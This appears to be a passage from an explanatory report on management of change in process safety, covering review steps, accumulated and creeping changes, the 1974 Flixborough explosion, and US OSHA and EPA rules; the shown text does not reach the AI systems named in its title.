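# Management of change in process safety, accumulated small modifications, and revisions to verified AI systems

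## What is management of change, and how does a review proceed?

Management of change (MOC) is the written procedure by which the operator of a hazardous plant proposes, reviews, authorises and records a modification before making it. Refineries, chemical works and gas plants use it for changes ranging from new reactors to new gaskets. It became standard after accidents such as the one at Flixborough, England, in 1974, where a temporary bypass pipe failed and 28 people died. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Introduction to Management of Change*, the procedure helps ensure that a change does not inadvertently introduce new hazards or unknowingly raise the risk of existing ones. A company may still choose to run a greater risk, but it should do so deliberately.

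### Why a modification can undo a safe design

Process safety deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases rather than falls and cuts. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates it to protect workers. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* describe a plant's protection as a series of lines of defence. Operators first keep the chemicals inside the equipment by running and maintaining it as designed. If that fails, vents send the material to a scrubber, a flare or an overflow tank. The next lines of defence are sprinklers and dikes, which limit the damage once something has escaped, and then evacuation plans and emergency crews.

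All of these depend on figures set during design, and a modification elsewhere can make those figures wrong. Feltoe (2013), in *Recognising Small Plant Changes*, describes a plant that had raised its throughput until one control valve was running 95 percent open. Staff changed the valve's trim, the internal parts that govern how much it lets through, so that it could pass more. But engineers had sized a relief valve downstream for the flow expected if the control valve failed fully open with its old trim. The plant's overpressure protection was now in doubt, although nobody had touched the relief valve. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says that a change can affect parts of the plant far from it, so a hazard review should consider the whole plant.

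A process hazard analysis (PHA) is a structured study that records how a process could cause a fire, explosion or toxic release, and what prevents it. One common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the process section by section, using guidewords to identify deviations such as "more flow" or "no flow". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and what safeguards exist. The analysis describes the plant as it was when the team studied it. Later modifications may make parts of the analysis false, so each one needs its own review.

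### What counts as a change

OSHA's guidelines define a change as any modification to equipment, procedures, raw materials or processing conditions other than a replacement in kind. This includes new alarm settings, revisions to computer programs, and running the process outside its established limits, even if the equipment is unchanged. The insurance broker Marsh also counts changes to the organisation that supports the plant, and its *Management of change* (2023) states that removing an item or a safeguard needs the same treatment as adding one.

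The exemption for replacements in kind makes the procedure workable, since a plant replaces worn parts every day, but definitions of the term differ. OSHA requires only that the replacement satisfy the design specification. AIChE's glossary entry, *Replacement-in-kind (RIK)*, allows an identical item or an alternative that the specification expressly provides for, as long as the alternative does not harm the use of that item or associated ones. Feltoe wants the same make, model and version, because any looser wording leaves room for discretion and lets the boundary of the exemption move.

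Two cases lend some support to his strictness, because in each somebody compared one property of a replacement part and assumed the others were acceptable. *Change Identification Issue*, from the risk consultancy ABS Group, describes a site whose procedure exempted "similar or better" materials from review. The maintenance department fitted a stiffer gasket in a line carrying sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas, and asked for no review because it considered a longer-lasting gasket superior. The gasket did not seal at the old bolt tightness, and the gas escaped. *Management of Change Reviews for Small Modifications* (Olsen, 2022) describes technicians who replaced obsolete pressure transmitters on a high-pressure gas line with new ones scaled to the same operating range. The bodies of the new transmitters had a different pressure rating, and several leaked.

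A temporary change also needs a review. It is authorised for a stated period, after which the plant must remove it or review it again. Marsh reports a 2012 accident in which staff hurriedly connected a pressure transmitter to a pump's suction line with light tubing. They considered the job temporary and held no change review. About three years later the tubing ruptured, liquid at 360°C leaked and caught fire, and the fire destroyed the plant.

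### One pump, from the storeroom to the close-out

Suppose a centrifugal pump feeding a light hydrocarbon liquid to a reactor fails one night. The storeroom has another pump of the same make and model that fits the same pipes and bolts, but its impeller, the spinning wheel that drives the liquid, is 10 percent wider. The example is invented, but its pressures come from a worked calculation in *Avoid Pressure-Relief System Pitfalls* (Phillips, 2016).

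Before any reviewer is involved, a fitter, a storekeeper and perhaps the supervisor who issues the work permit decide in a few minutes whether this is a replacement in kind. The model number matches and the plant is losing production. Marsh lists impeller size among the typical changes that need review, but the list helps only if someone on the night shift knows that the two impellers differ. In a sidebar in Hansen and Gammel's *Management of Change* (2008), Vickie Chapman describes a similar case, in which a pump rated at 300 gallons a minute fails and the only substitute moves 200. She rightly calls for a review, since the lower flow could starve the reactor or make the supply tank overflow. She also accepts a 300-gallon substitute as a replacement in kind because the flow ratings match. By that reasoning, Olsen's transmitters would also have counted as replacements in kind.

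Every later step depends on someone submitting a request. If the fitter mistakes the pump for a replacement in kind, nobody submits one, so nobody calculates a pressure, corrects a drawing or tells the operators. The change records will look in order because they hold only what people submitted. Checks outside the review might still expose the mistake. In one of Feltoe's cases, somebody disabled a protection system by installing the wrong solenoid, the electrical device that drives a valve, and the next full test of the system revealed the error. Marsh recommends that auditors look for work orders carried out without a change review, and that sites report every such discovery as a near miss. These are good practices, but the wrong pump will have been running for some time before they reveal it.

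If the fitter does notice, he or the shift engineer writes a request. OSHA's guidelines suggest including a description of the change, its purpose, its technical basis, the safety considerations, and its duration if it is temporary. Reviewers will mostly see this form and its attachments, seldom the pump, so "Replace failed pump with spare of same model" would be true but useless to them. Many companies allow a lighter procedure in emergencies, and Hansen and Gammel observe that the paperwork is often never completed afterwards. ABS Group's *Change Control Issue* describes an overnight emergency in which staff replaced a failed gate valve with a ball valve and skipped the review to save time. Peroxide trapped inside the ball decomposed, and the valve ruptured.

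A project lead or coordinator then screens the request, deciding which specialists should review it and how thorough the hazard review should be. Olsen points out that a review will not happen if nobody identifies the need for it. A specialist in rotating equipment is an obvious choice for a pump. An electrical engineer should also review the request, because the power a pump absorbs varies with the cube of its impeller's diameter. Increasing the diameter by 10 percent raises the power by about 33 percent, which the motor may not be able to supply. Hydraulic Institute's *Reducing Impeller Size for Oversized Pump to Reduce Energy Consumption* (2025) applies the same rule to save electricity by reducing the diameter. The engineer responsible for relief valves is the easiest person to forget, since the request doesn't mention any. Olsen therefore wants a separate screening form for process safety,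 signed by a process safety practitioner.

The coordinator also chooses between a checklist and a full HAZOP. OSHA's guidelines accept a checklist where the impact is minor and well understood, which is a little circular, because somebody has to understand the impact before the review that is supposed to establish it. HSE says a competent person other than the HAZOP chairman should make the choice, considering the worst accident the modification could cause. Hansen and Gammel find that many companies give no clear guidance on this choice, and that people then tend to skip the analysis because of cost or schedule.

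In the hazard review itself, the guideword that matters for this pump is "more pressure". If somebody closes a valve downstream while the pump is running, the pressure at the outlet climbs to a maximum that Phillips calculates as follows:

outlet pressure = suction pressure + (pump head × specific gravity ÷ 2.304)

Pressures are in pounds per square inch (psi), head is the height in feet to which the pump can raise the liquid, and specific gravity is the liquid's density relative to water. With a suction pressure of 100 psi, a head of 425 feet and a specific gravity of 0.6, the old pump reaches 211 psi. The pressure in the downstream pipework should not exceed 225 psi, so the designers could ignore the possibility of a blocked outlet when they sized the relief valves.

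Head varies roughly with the square of the impeller's diameter, according to Chemical Processing's *Centrifugal Pumps*, so the wider impeller gives about 21 percent more head and raises the outlet pressure to 234 psi. The old safety margin, the distance between the worst expected condition and the limit, was 14 psi. The new pump exceeds the limit by 9 psi. The actual pressure may be slightly higher, because the square rule understates how much head a pump loses when a workshop trims its impeller, and so presumably how much it gains from a wider one. A careful reviewer would ask the manufacturer for the actual figures.

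None of this is difficult, but someone in the room has to think of a closed valve and know why the relief valves are the size they are. HAZOP can also miss hazards. In another of Feltoe's examples, engineers followed all the relevant codes when they modified a platform during a shutdown. When the plant started up, a nearby steam line expanded with the heat, pressed against the platform and cracked. Feltoe thinks a site visit with someone who knew the line might have caught the problem.

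The findings go to an approver, who authorises, amends or rejects the change. AIChE notes that the approver is often independent of the review team. In this case, the approver could reasonably have the workshop machine the impeller down to the old diameter, or have the plant wait for the right pump. Suppose the production department likes the extra flow, and the approver allows the wider impeller on condition that the plant installs a suitable relief valve and a stronger motor. Marsh warns that the hazard review may need repeating on the changed design. An approver mostly sees signatures and a list of actions, usually while colleagues wait for the answer. Olsen's remark that one purpose of MOC is to slow things down therefore applies most at this step.

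Before startup, engineers mark up the piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show every pipe, valve and instrument, and revise the operating procedures to suit the new pressures and flows. The work is dull, and people put it off. Hansen and Gammel call it the litmus test of the whole procedure and say that a field audit of completed changes often finds records that no longer match the equipment. These outdated records cause problems at the next modification, because reviewers use the drawings as the baseline against which they compare the proposal. ABS Group describes an instrument air line that installers had to reroute around a water pipe missing from the designer's drawings. The detour left a low point where contaminants collected, and nobody had recognised the rerouting as a change that required review.

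Operators and maintenance staff need to know about the new pump before it starts. Purchasing and storeroom staff also need to know, so that they don't supply the wrong spare again. Hansen and Gammel report that companies commonly fail to record who attended training, or start up before the training has taken place.

Then a group inspects the equipment for the pre-startup safety review, which checks that the installation matches the approved design and that procedures and training are in place. The reviewers can read the rating plates on the relief valve and the motor, but the impeller that prompted the review is hidden inside its casing, so they rely on paperwork or the fitter's word for it. Hansen and Gammel also find required checks for which no record exists.

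Close-out covers the work that could wait until after startup: final "as built" drawings, the new spare parts, an entry for the relief valve in the inspection schedule, and, for a temporary change, the return to the original design. Marsh recommends keeping the file open until all of this is done, though it is tempting to move on once the pump works. In a 2003 paper cited by Hansen and Gammel, the consultants Ozog and Stickles wrote that a medium-sized plant may well have more than 1,000 open changes. Their figure is an impression from practice, not a survey result, but even a fraction of that number would mean that reviewers regularly work from outdated records.

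### Three routes by which changes accumulate

Reviewers assessed the pump modification on its own. A plant makes many such modifications, and their combined effect, called accumulated change, can become dangerous in three ways.

One is that the plant reviews each change separately, and nobody checks their combined effect. The old pump has an outlet pressure of 211 psi and a limit of 225. One request would raise the suction pressure by 10 psi, which brings the outlet to 221. Another would fit an impeller 4 percent wider, which brings it to 220. Each is acceptable alone, but together they bring it to 230, and a reviewer who works from an outdated data sheet will not notice. Shared services such as cooling water, electricity and flares are prone to this problem even where the records are good, because each user adds a small load and may regard the supply as somebody else's concern. ABS Group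 describes a site that installed one oil cooler after another without considering the cooling system as a whole, until the first hot day overloaded it. The account mentions a change review only for the last cooler, so some of the earlier ones may never have had one.

Other changes get no review because people mistake them for replacements in kind or never submit them. The spare pump would have gone unreviewed if the fitter had been less attentive. The decision to make a change may also come from well outside the plant. At another site in ABS Group's collection, the purchasing department switched suppliers to save money, and the feed material arrived at twice its former concentration. The MOC system did not flag the switch because the material was nominally the same, and improper mixing ruined a batch of product.

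The remaining route is creeping change, which nobody decides to make. Conditions shift gradually, in steps too small to attract attention. Marsh's examples are feedstock that stays near the edge of its permitted range for long periods, equipment that runs constantly at its operating limit, and vibrating pipework that staff once found odd and now ignore. Phillips's formula shows how such a drift could make even the original pump unsafe. If the liquid's specific gravity slowly rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the blocked-outlet pressure rises from 211 to 229 psi with the old impeller still in place. Marsh lists creeping change among the things that a site may leave outside its formal procedure, and asks instead that key staff know the concept and be willing to start a review when they suspect it. A review then depends entirely on staff recognising the change, although creeping changes are the hardest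 to recognise.

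## What went wrong at Flixborough, and was the bypass pipe the only unreviewed change?

The Flixborough works in north Lincolnshire made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. It belonged to Nypro, a joint company of Dutch State Mines and Britain's National Coal Board. At about 4.53 pm on Saturday 1 June 1974, a cloud of flammable vapour exploded at the works with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged 1,821 houses. The fullest account is *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the Department of Employment's report of a Court of Inquiry that sat for 70 days and heard 173 witnesses. The Court concluded that one modification, a bypass pipe fitted in place of a reactor, had destroyed the integrity of a well-designed plant. Its witnesses also described changes to the staff and to how they ran the plant, which nobody had reviewed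 either.

### From a water spray to a missing reactor

The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a liquid comparable to petrol, by blowing air through it in a line of six reactors. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid ran down the line by gravity. The cyclohexane was at 155°C, about 75 degrees above its normal boiling point, and stayed liquid only because the plant held it at 8.8 kg/cm² (1 kg/cm² is roughly atmospheric pressure). If it escaped, much of it would vaporise at once.

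*Flixborough 50 Years On*, by Turney, begins its chronology in late 1973, when Nypro switched off the reactors' stirrers to save power during a miners' overtime ban. The process seemed no less efficient without them, so they stayed off. Staff had also been spraying cooling water on small cyclohexane leaks. The water contained nitrate, which can crack mild steel under stress, but the managers did not know this. On the evening of 27 March 1974, cyclohexane appeared on the outside of Reactor 5, and the next morning the area's manager found a crack about six feet long in its half-inch mild steel shell. The reactor's stainless steel lining had stopped the crack from leaking until it was very long.

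By then Nypro had no works engineer. The last one, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year. The services engineer, whose qualification was in electrical engineering, coordinated the department in the meantime, and the Court thought Nypro should never have asked him to. The company knew it was weak in engineering and had told its engineers to call J. F. Hughes, a senior engineer at a Coal Board subsidiary, if they had problems, but nobody called him about Reactor 5.

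Six people met on 28 March and agreed to take out Reactor 5, connect Reactor 4 directly to Reactor 6, and restart. Only A. B. Blackman, the engineer for that area, was seriously worried about restarting before anyone had explained the crack or inspected the other five reactors. Nobody treated the connection as more than routine plumbing, or noticed that the two openings were at different heights. The Court accepted that nobody had knowingly put production before safety, but it had no doubt that the wish to resume production had made them overlook the danger.

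The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. Fitters welded three lengths of it into a dog-leg with a sloping middle section and bolted the assembly to the 28-inch stub pipes that had served Reactor 5. Each stub contained an expansion bellows, a corrugated steel sleeve that lets pipework lengthen as it heats up. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe was ready by the evening of 29 March, and the plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April.

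Somebody calculated that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and that a straight one could withstand the working pressure. Both results were correct, but the bypass pipe was not straight. Nobody calculated the turning moment that the bend would create or the sideways force on the bellows, or checked whether the pipe might buckle at its mitre joints, the angled welds between its three lengths. Nobody consulted the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, and the guide clearly warned against using two bellows out of line in one pipe without adequate support.

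Four scaffold poles supported the bypass pipe at Flixborough. Fitters had put them up to keep the pipe's weight off the bellows during assembly, and the poles were probably adequate for that. But nothing held the pipe down or stopped it moving sideways. Blackman had sketched proper supports attached to the reactor plinth, but nobody built them and he did not insist.

### Why the dog-leg was unstable

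The thrust on the end of a pipe equals the pressure multiplied by the area. A 28-inch bore has an area of about 3,970 cm², so 8.8 kg/cm² produces a thrust of 35 tonnes. The Department of Employment report gives 38 tonnes. The bellows probably account for the difference, because the Court defined the thrust by their effective area, and their folds extend beyond the bore. At the same pressure, a thrust of 38 tonnes requires an area of about 4,320 cm², or a circle 29.2 inches across. Engineers usually measure the effective diameter halfway up the folds, so folds a little over an inch deep would be enough. The Court published no figure for the effective area, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

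In the original plant, a short straight pipe connected each reactor to the next, and the thrusts at its two ends lined up. The dog-leg put them on parallel lines 14 inches apart, so together they tried to rotate the pipe. Only the bellows resisted, with a sideways force that follows from the geometry:

shear force = thrust × vertical offset ÷ distance between the bellows

The Court put the sideways force on the bellows at about 2.8 tonnes, though bellows should carry none. (Turney calls the 38-tonne thrust a turning moment, but the moment is the thrust multiplied by the offset, or about 13.5 tonne-metres.) Bellows under a sideways force can suddenly lose their shape, which engineers call squirm. The same forces bend the pipe, most severely at the mitres.

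Investigators from the Safety in Mines Research Establishment built a replica of the bypass on the site and heated it. At 160°C both bellows squirmed when the pressure reached 9.8 kg/cm², but they did not leak, and one burst at 14.6. In a separate test at room temperature, the pipe buckled at 18.5. The plant's safety valves opened at 11, so these results seemed to show that the bypass should have survived any pressure the plant could reach.

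D. E. Newland, a professor of engineering at Sheffield, explained why the replica might have behaved differently from the real pipe. The replica held only a little gas, so its pressure dropped as soon as the bellows distorted. In the real plant, vapour from the reactors would have kept up the pressure. The pipe would have swung downwards, and its momentum could have folded it at the lower mitre. By his estimate, the two ends would then have moved towards each other at about 40 miles an hour and torn off the bellows. Soft bellows were safer than stiff ones because they squirmed at a lower pressure, often too low for the pipe to fold.

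Newland calculated the pressures at which squirm could lead to this collapse. The probability of collapse was low at 9.3 kg/cm² if the assembly was at 150°C, and at 9.1 kg/cm² if it was at 160°C, so at the working temperature of 155°C the danger began at about 9.2 kg/cm².

### Why the pressure test found nothing

Before the restart, Nypro filled the system with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm² and looked for leaks. It found none, but this was no evidence that the bypass was strong enough. The metal was cold, and at room temperature the bellows investigators later tested did not squirm until 11.2 to 11.6 kg/cm². Even if the bellows in the bypass had squirmed, they would have stayed gas-tight, so someone looking only for leaks might have missed it.

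The British Standard required a strength test, normally with water, at 1.3 times the design pressure or more. The Court believed that a test above 11 kg/cm² would almost certainly have made the assembly fail, and so would have prevented the disaster. That may be slightly too confident, because the standard was, as the Court complained, ambiguous about what "design pressure" meant. If it meant the working pressure of 8.8 kg/cm², the minimum test pressure was 11.4 before any correction for temperature. That is within the range where cold bellows squirmed, so a stiff pair might just have survived. If it meant the safety-valve setting, the minimum was 14.3, the figure Turney uses, and none of the bellows in the cold tests kept its shape at anything near that pressure.

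Water would also have made the test safer. It hardly compresses, so a pipe that bursts under water pressure releases little energy, whereas a burst under nitrogen at the same pressure could have killed the testers.

### The start-up on 1 June

The bypass ran for two months without trouble, although one witness noticed that it seemed to lift slightly off its poles under pressure. During that time workers insulated it, which kept the bellows hotter than at the April start-up. On 29 May the plant shut down to repair a leak elsewhere.

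During a start-up, the automatic pressure control was out of action and operators released excess gas by hand. At least one technician would let the pressure reach 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² before doing so. This was harmless in the original plant, because the safety valves would open at 11 kg/cm² and the rest of the plant could withstand that pressure. With the bypass in place, the highest pressure operators regularly allowed was about the same as the lowest at which the pipe might collapse. Nobody in the control room could have known that the safety margin was gone.

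On the morning of 1 June the pressure reached 9.1 or 9.2 and the bypass held, probably because the adjacent reactors were still fairly cool. By the afternoon those reactors could have been at full temperature. Nitrogen was short until a delivery due at midnight, so the staff had a reason to release as little gas as possible. The explosion killed everyone in the control room and destroyed the instruments and records for the last shift, so the Court had to infer what happened. It thought the pressure had quite possibly reached 9.2 again, or a little more, this time with the assembly hot. It refused to blame the operators, who had done nothing careless.

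### The rival explanations

By Newland's figures, this sequence had a low probability. The Court admitted that it would readily abandon this explanation for a more likely one, and advisers to Nypro and its insurers believed they had found it. Investigators had discovered a 50-inch split in an 8-inch pipe behind the reactors, and two loose bolts on a valve nearby. The advisers proposed that cyclohexane had leaked past the loose bolts into the insulated box around the valve, where residues slowly heated up and set the vapour alight. In their account, a flame from the box then weakened a bend in the pipe until it split. The vapour from the split exploded, and this first, smaller blast knocked down the bypass.

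The Court agreed that the bolts had probably been loose, but rejected most of the rest. In laboratory tests, residues from the process did not self-heat below 215°C, and the pipe ran at 155°C. The leak would have had to go unnoticed for at least a month at a plant where everybody watched for leaks. The flame had to heat the pipe to about 925°C to split it in time, without melting the aluminium box that directed the flame, and aluminium melts at about 650°C. The theory also required that the flame not set off a sprinkler sensor less than two feet away, which operated at 68°C. The Court compared the theory to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another. Even two metallurgists advising Nypro thought the most direct interpretation of the metal was that the pipe had split during the disaster, as it heated up, though they did not rule out other interpretations.

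These are good reasons to reject the 8-inch theory, but they are weaker support for the Court's own explanation, which it reached partly by elimination. Elimination is reliable only if every candidate has been considered, and another was proposed soon afterwards. According to Turney, Ralph King of the Health and Safety Laboratory suggested that water had collected in the system, mixed suddenly with the hot cyclohexane and flashed into steam. Later experiments by Tim Snee at the same laboratory produced a sudden pressure rise of almost 4 bar (about 4 kg/cm²), enough to take the plant past its safety-valve setting. A surge like that would explain why the bypass failed on that day after two months of normal running. It might also connect the accident to the stirrers, since water settles out more easily in an unstirred liquid.

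Snee showed that a surge was possible, but not that the reactors contained enough water on 1 June to cause one. The records that might have settled the question no longer exist, and Turney thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will now improve on the Court's conclusion. Which explanation is correct matters less for management of change than it did for the insurers, because in all three the bypass released the main cloud. No party at the inquiry disputed that. King also thought that a surge would probably not have ruptured sound pipework.

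### What the Court and the engineers recommended

The Court first recommended that companies design, construct, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant. It also recommended that, after any significant modification to a pressure system containing hazardous materials, a person recognised by the authorities as competent should inspect and test the system before it ran again. The Court wanted to extend the existing rules on modified steam boilers to these systems, clarify the meaning of "design pressure", and make the test with water compulsory. When a post was vacant, it advised special care over decisions the holder would normally make, which at Flixborough would have meant consulting Hughes. It also wanted every engineer to learn the basics of other branches of engineering, because Nypro's senior staff were chemical engineers and had not recognised a simple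 mechanical problem.

The Department of Employment report's summary calls the disaster a coincidence of unlikely errors that was very unlikely to happen again. This seems too generous to the industry, because the errors were hardly independent. The missing calculations, the unread guide, the inadequate supports and the omitted strength test are all what one would expect when people in a hurry, with no mechanical engineer among them, believe they are doing a plumbing job. Other plants could easily have been in the same hurry and lacked the same specialist.

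Engineers proposed something close to modern MOC almost at once, before British regulations on major hazards were introduced. Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, quotes *Are your Plant Modifications Safe?*, an article from the first issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin* in 1975. It recommended that every works should check expenditure proposals, however small, for wrong materials and for unforeseen effects on relief valves, trips and other safety systems. It also recommended thorough HAZOPs of minor modifications and of changes to process conditions, operating procedures and materials.

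That list went further than the Court's recommendations on modifications, which dealt with equipment. Switching off the stirrers, for example, required no design work and left nothing to pressure-test. A check on spending would also have missed it, since the purpose was to save power. The article would have required a review only because its list also included changes to how the plant ran.

### Which of the changes would a review have caught?

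The bypass would certainly have needed a change review because it differed from the original in size and shape, so it was not a replacement in kind. A reviewer who read the manufacturer's guide would have stopped it. Turney judges that the *Bulletin*'s system, together with the Court's engineering standards, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. He is probably right, but the result would have depended on who reviewed the change. If Nypro had chosen reviewers from its own engineering staff, none of them would have been a professionally qualified mechanical engineer. A HAZOP team can consider "more pressure" and still approve a pipe that all its members believe is strong enough. If the procedure had required a mechanical engineer's signature, somebody would have had to call Hughes, but if it had accepted any manager's signature, the pipe might still have been authorised.

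Restarting with five uninspected reactors might not count as a change under a narrow definition, because it altered no equipment. Hughes told the inquiry that he would have insisted on inspecting the reactors first. None of the five failed, but inspecting them would have kept the plant shut for several days, and the Court believed that somebody would have noticed at least some of the problems with the bypass in that time.

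The water spray would probably have escaped review, since it must have looked like housekeeping. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Mundy doubts that Nypro would have found the danger even with a review. The review would have needed a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew what nitrate does to steel, and they would have had to share what they knew.

A reviewer would have been right to accept the technician's start-up habit before the bypass existed, and the insulation on the pipe would have looked routine. Each became dangerous only in combination with the bypass. Controlling this accumulated change did not need a special method, because a competent review of the bypass would have dealt with all three changes. A bypass strong enough for the safety-valve setting of 11 kg/cm² would have tolerated the extra heat and an operating pressure of 9.2 kg/cm². Switching off the stirrers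 is harder to judge. If King was right about the water, it may have allowed pressures that the safety valves could not control, and a reviewer in 1973 would have had to foresee an effect that nobody had yet described.

The works engineer's departure did the most damage, because it removed the person most likely to question everything else. It is also the change a review is least likely to cover. Companies now apply MOC to planned reorganisations, and Nypro had one under way in 1974. But nobody at Nypro proposed that the engineer leave, and Turney points out that even today a resignation would not necessarily trigger a review. Mundy adds that the industry still manages personnel changes inconsistently, partly because people can leave at any time and some kinds of competence are hard to measure. Turney recommends arranging cover before anyone leaves, from elsewhere in a large company or from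 consultants for a small one. Nypro had arranged cover, but it left the decision to call Hughes to people who did not realise they needed him.

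## What do the rules require, and do any of them count changes together?

Britain had no law on change review in 1974, so Nypro didn't break one. The United States has had one since 1992. It requires hazardous plants to review nearly every modification before making it, but lets them review each one separately. It addresses accumulated change only indirectly, by requiring plants to update their hazard analysis every five years. European law works much the same way. The clearest exception is Australia's offshore rules, which address the combined effect of a series of modifications.

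### A rule that leaves the method to the employer

OSHA issued its process safety standard in February 1992, after a run of disasters that included the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. In the preamble, published as *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), OSHA names Flixborough among the accidents that led Europe to adopt its own law, the Seveso Directive. In November 1990, while OSHA was still collecting comments on its July draft, Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments, which required the standard to include written procedures for managing change and a periodic review of each plant's hazard assessment. The draft already covered management of change, so the Act mainly prevented OSHA from dropping it.

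OSHA wrote a performance standard, which states what an employer must achieve and leaves the method to the employer. It had concluded from a programme of special inspections that detailed specifications tend to freeze technology. For example, some commenters wanted a minimum of 40 hours of training, but OSHA (1992) refused to set any number because plants and their employees differ so much. The paragraph on change also prescribes no method of hazard review and sets no level of risk at which an employer must reject a change.

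### What the American rule requires

The standard is section 1910.119 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and paragraph (l) deals with change. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* gives the text in force on 13 August 2026. The standard covers any process with at least a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, or with 10,000 pounds or more of a flammable gas or of a liquid with a flashpoint below 100°F. Retail sites, oil and gas drilling, and remote sites that are normally unoccupied are exempt. So are flammable liquids in unpressurised tanks if they stay below their boiling point without chilling. The cyclohexane at Flixborough would not have qualified for that exemption because it was under pressure and far above its boiling point.

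Paragraph (l) applies to changes in process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to changes in facilities that affect a covered process. Congress's list did not include procedures. Adding them helps cover a case like Flixborough's stirrers.

Before any such change, the employer's written procedure must address five matters:

- the technical basis for the change
- its impact on safety and health
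- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period necessary for the change
- the authorisation it requires

At Flixborough, the first of these would have obliged someone to justify the design of the dog-leg pipe. But an employer can address a matter badly, and the paragraph would not have required Nypro to consult the bellows manufacturer's guide. Another part of the standard does require employers to document that equipment complies with good engineering practice.

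Operators, and any maintenance and contract workers whose tasks the change affects, must receive training in the change before the affected part of the process starts up. The employer must also update the operating procedures and the process safety information, which is the written facts about the plant, including its piping and instrumentation diagrams, the design basis of its relief valves, and its safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure and flow.

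OSHA requires a pre-startup safety review of a modified facility only if the modification is significant enough to require a change in the process safety information. Congress had asked for a review of all newly installed or modified equipment. OSHA's narrower wording saves a lot of work on trivial jobs, but it means that one mistake can remove two safeguards. If the engineers who fit the wider impeller do not realise that it changes the design basis of the relief valves, they will not update the records and may also conclude that no pre-startup review is needed.

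Training has a similar gap. OSHA first proposed annual refresher training. Chevron asked for every three years, pointing out that the paragraph on change would already require training for all covered changes. OSHA settled on at least every three years. That interval is reasonable for changes that someone submits. If nobody submits a change, operators get no training in it beforehand, and the refresher course will teach them procedures that omit it.

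### Spare parts and temporary changes

Replacements in kind are exempt from these requirements. OSHA's test compares the new part with the design specification, not with the worn part it replaces. This gives some protection against accumulated change, because successive replacements cannot drift in any property the specification fixes. They can still drift in properties it omits, such as the stiffness of the gasket in ABS Group's sulphur dioxide case.

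A different paragraph, on mechanical integrity, fills part of that gap. It requires the employer to ensure that maintenance materials and spare parts are suitable for the process they will be used in, with no exception for replacements in kind. An employer that installs a stiff gasket that leaks could breach this duty even if the replacement needed no change review. But the duty does not create a change record, so later reviewers may never learn that the part is different.

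The rule does not exempt temporary changes. Employers must address the necessary time period, the fourth of the five matters, but the rule sets no maximum and does not forbid renewals. OSHA's nonmandatory guidelines warn that temporary changes tend to become permanent unless somebody sets a time limit and monitors it. They also call for returning the plant to its original or designed condition afterwards. Under the rule itself, an employer who authorised a bypass for three years, with a stated reason, would have addressed the time period.

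### The baseline, the approver and the missing sum

Paragraph (l) doesn't specify a baseline. Reviewers will naturally start from the process safety information, which the employer has to update after each change that affects it, so the baseline changes with the plant. Reviewers need to know the plant as it is today, but nobody has to compare it with the original plant.

The pump from the first section had an outlet pressure of 211 psi and a limit of 225. Suppose five modifications over several years each add 2 psi, shrinking the safety margin from 14 psi to 4. Each reviewer sees a small increase and a result below the limit. If a sixth change raised the pressure to 226 psi, it would cross a documented limit, and the employer would have to deal with it. Until then, the rule does not require anyone to notice that most of the margin has gone.

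The employer's procedure determines who approves a change. OSHA doesn't approve individual changes, and the rule doesn't require an engineer from the relevant discipline to sign off. Companies in the United States still decide for themselves whether to require that signature, which would have forced somebody at Nypro to telephone Hughes.

The paragraph also does not require anyone to assess several changes together. It refers throughout to "the proposed change", in the singular. A reviewer could read the duty to consider the impact on safety more broadly, because a change's impact depends on the plant being changed. A good reviewer would do so and look at recent changes nearby. Even so, they would be asking whether earlier changes make this one dangerous, and could still miss that many individually harmless changes had added up to too much.

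Elsewhere in the same standard, OSHA does require employers to add quantities together. It defines any group of interconnected vessels as a single process, so an employer cannot stay below the threshold quantity by dividing a chemical among small connected tanks. The standard has no equivalent rule for dividing a large modification into small ones. In practice this omission matters less than it might, because small modifications also need a review, but splitting a project means that no single review covers the whole.

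### EPA's matching rule

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates many of the same plants to protect people and the environment outside them. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a history of the programme by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, explains that EPA modelled one set of its 1996 accident-prevention requirements on OSHA's standard. EPA's section on change, 40 CFR 68.75, follows OSHA's almost word for word, with "owner or operator" in place of "employer" and "stationary sources" in place of "facilities". The exemption, the five matters, and the duties to train staff and update documents are identical. EPA's rule therefore matches OSHA's on trigger, baseline, approver and combined effect.

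The eCFR lists amendments in 2017, 2019 and 2024 to EPA's section on process hazard analysis, but none to 68.75. The hazard analysis must now consider natural hazards, the danger to the public nearby, and any safety gaps between the codes to which the plant was designed and their current versions. The code comparison has a fixed starting point, the plant's design, but it measures how much the codes have changed since then. The plant itself could have changed a lot while its codes stayed the same.

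Owners must also audit their compliance at least every three years. After an accidental release that meets EPA's reporting criteria, a third party must do the next audit. An auditor checks whether the site's procedures are adequate and whether people follow them. But a site with a complete, signed review for every change could well pass the audit, whatever the combined effect of those changes.

### The five-year backstop

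The rules on change contain no cumulative test, so the main legal protection is revalidation. At least every five years, a team must update and revalidate the process hazard analysis so that it is consistent with "the current process". The team must have expertise in engineering and operations. At least one member must be an employee with experience of that process, and one must know the method of analysis. EPA imposes the same duty and accepts a revalidation done for OSHA.

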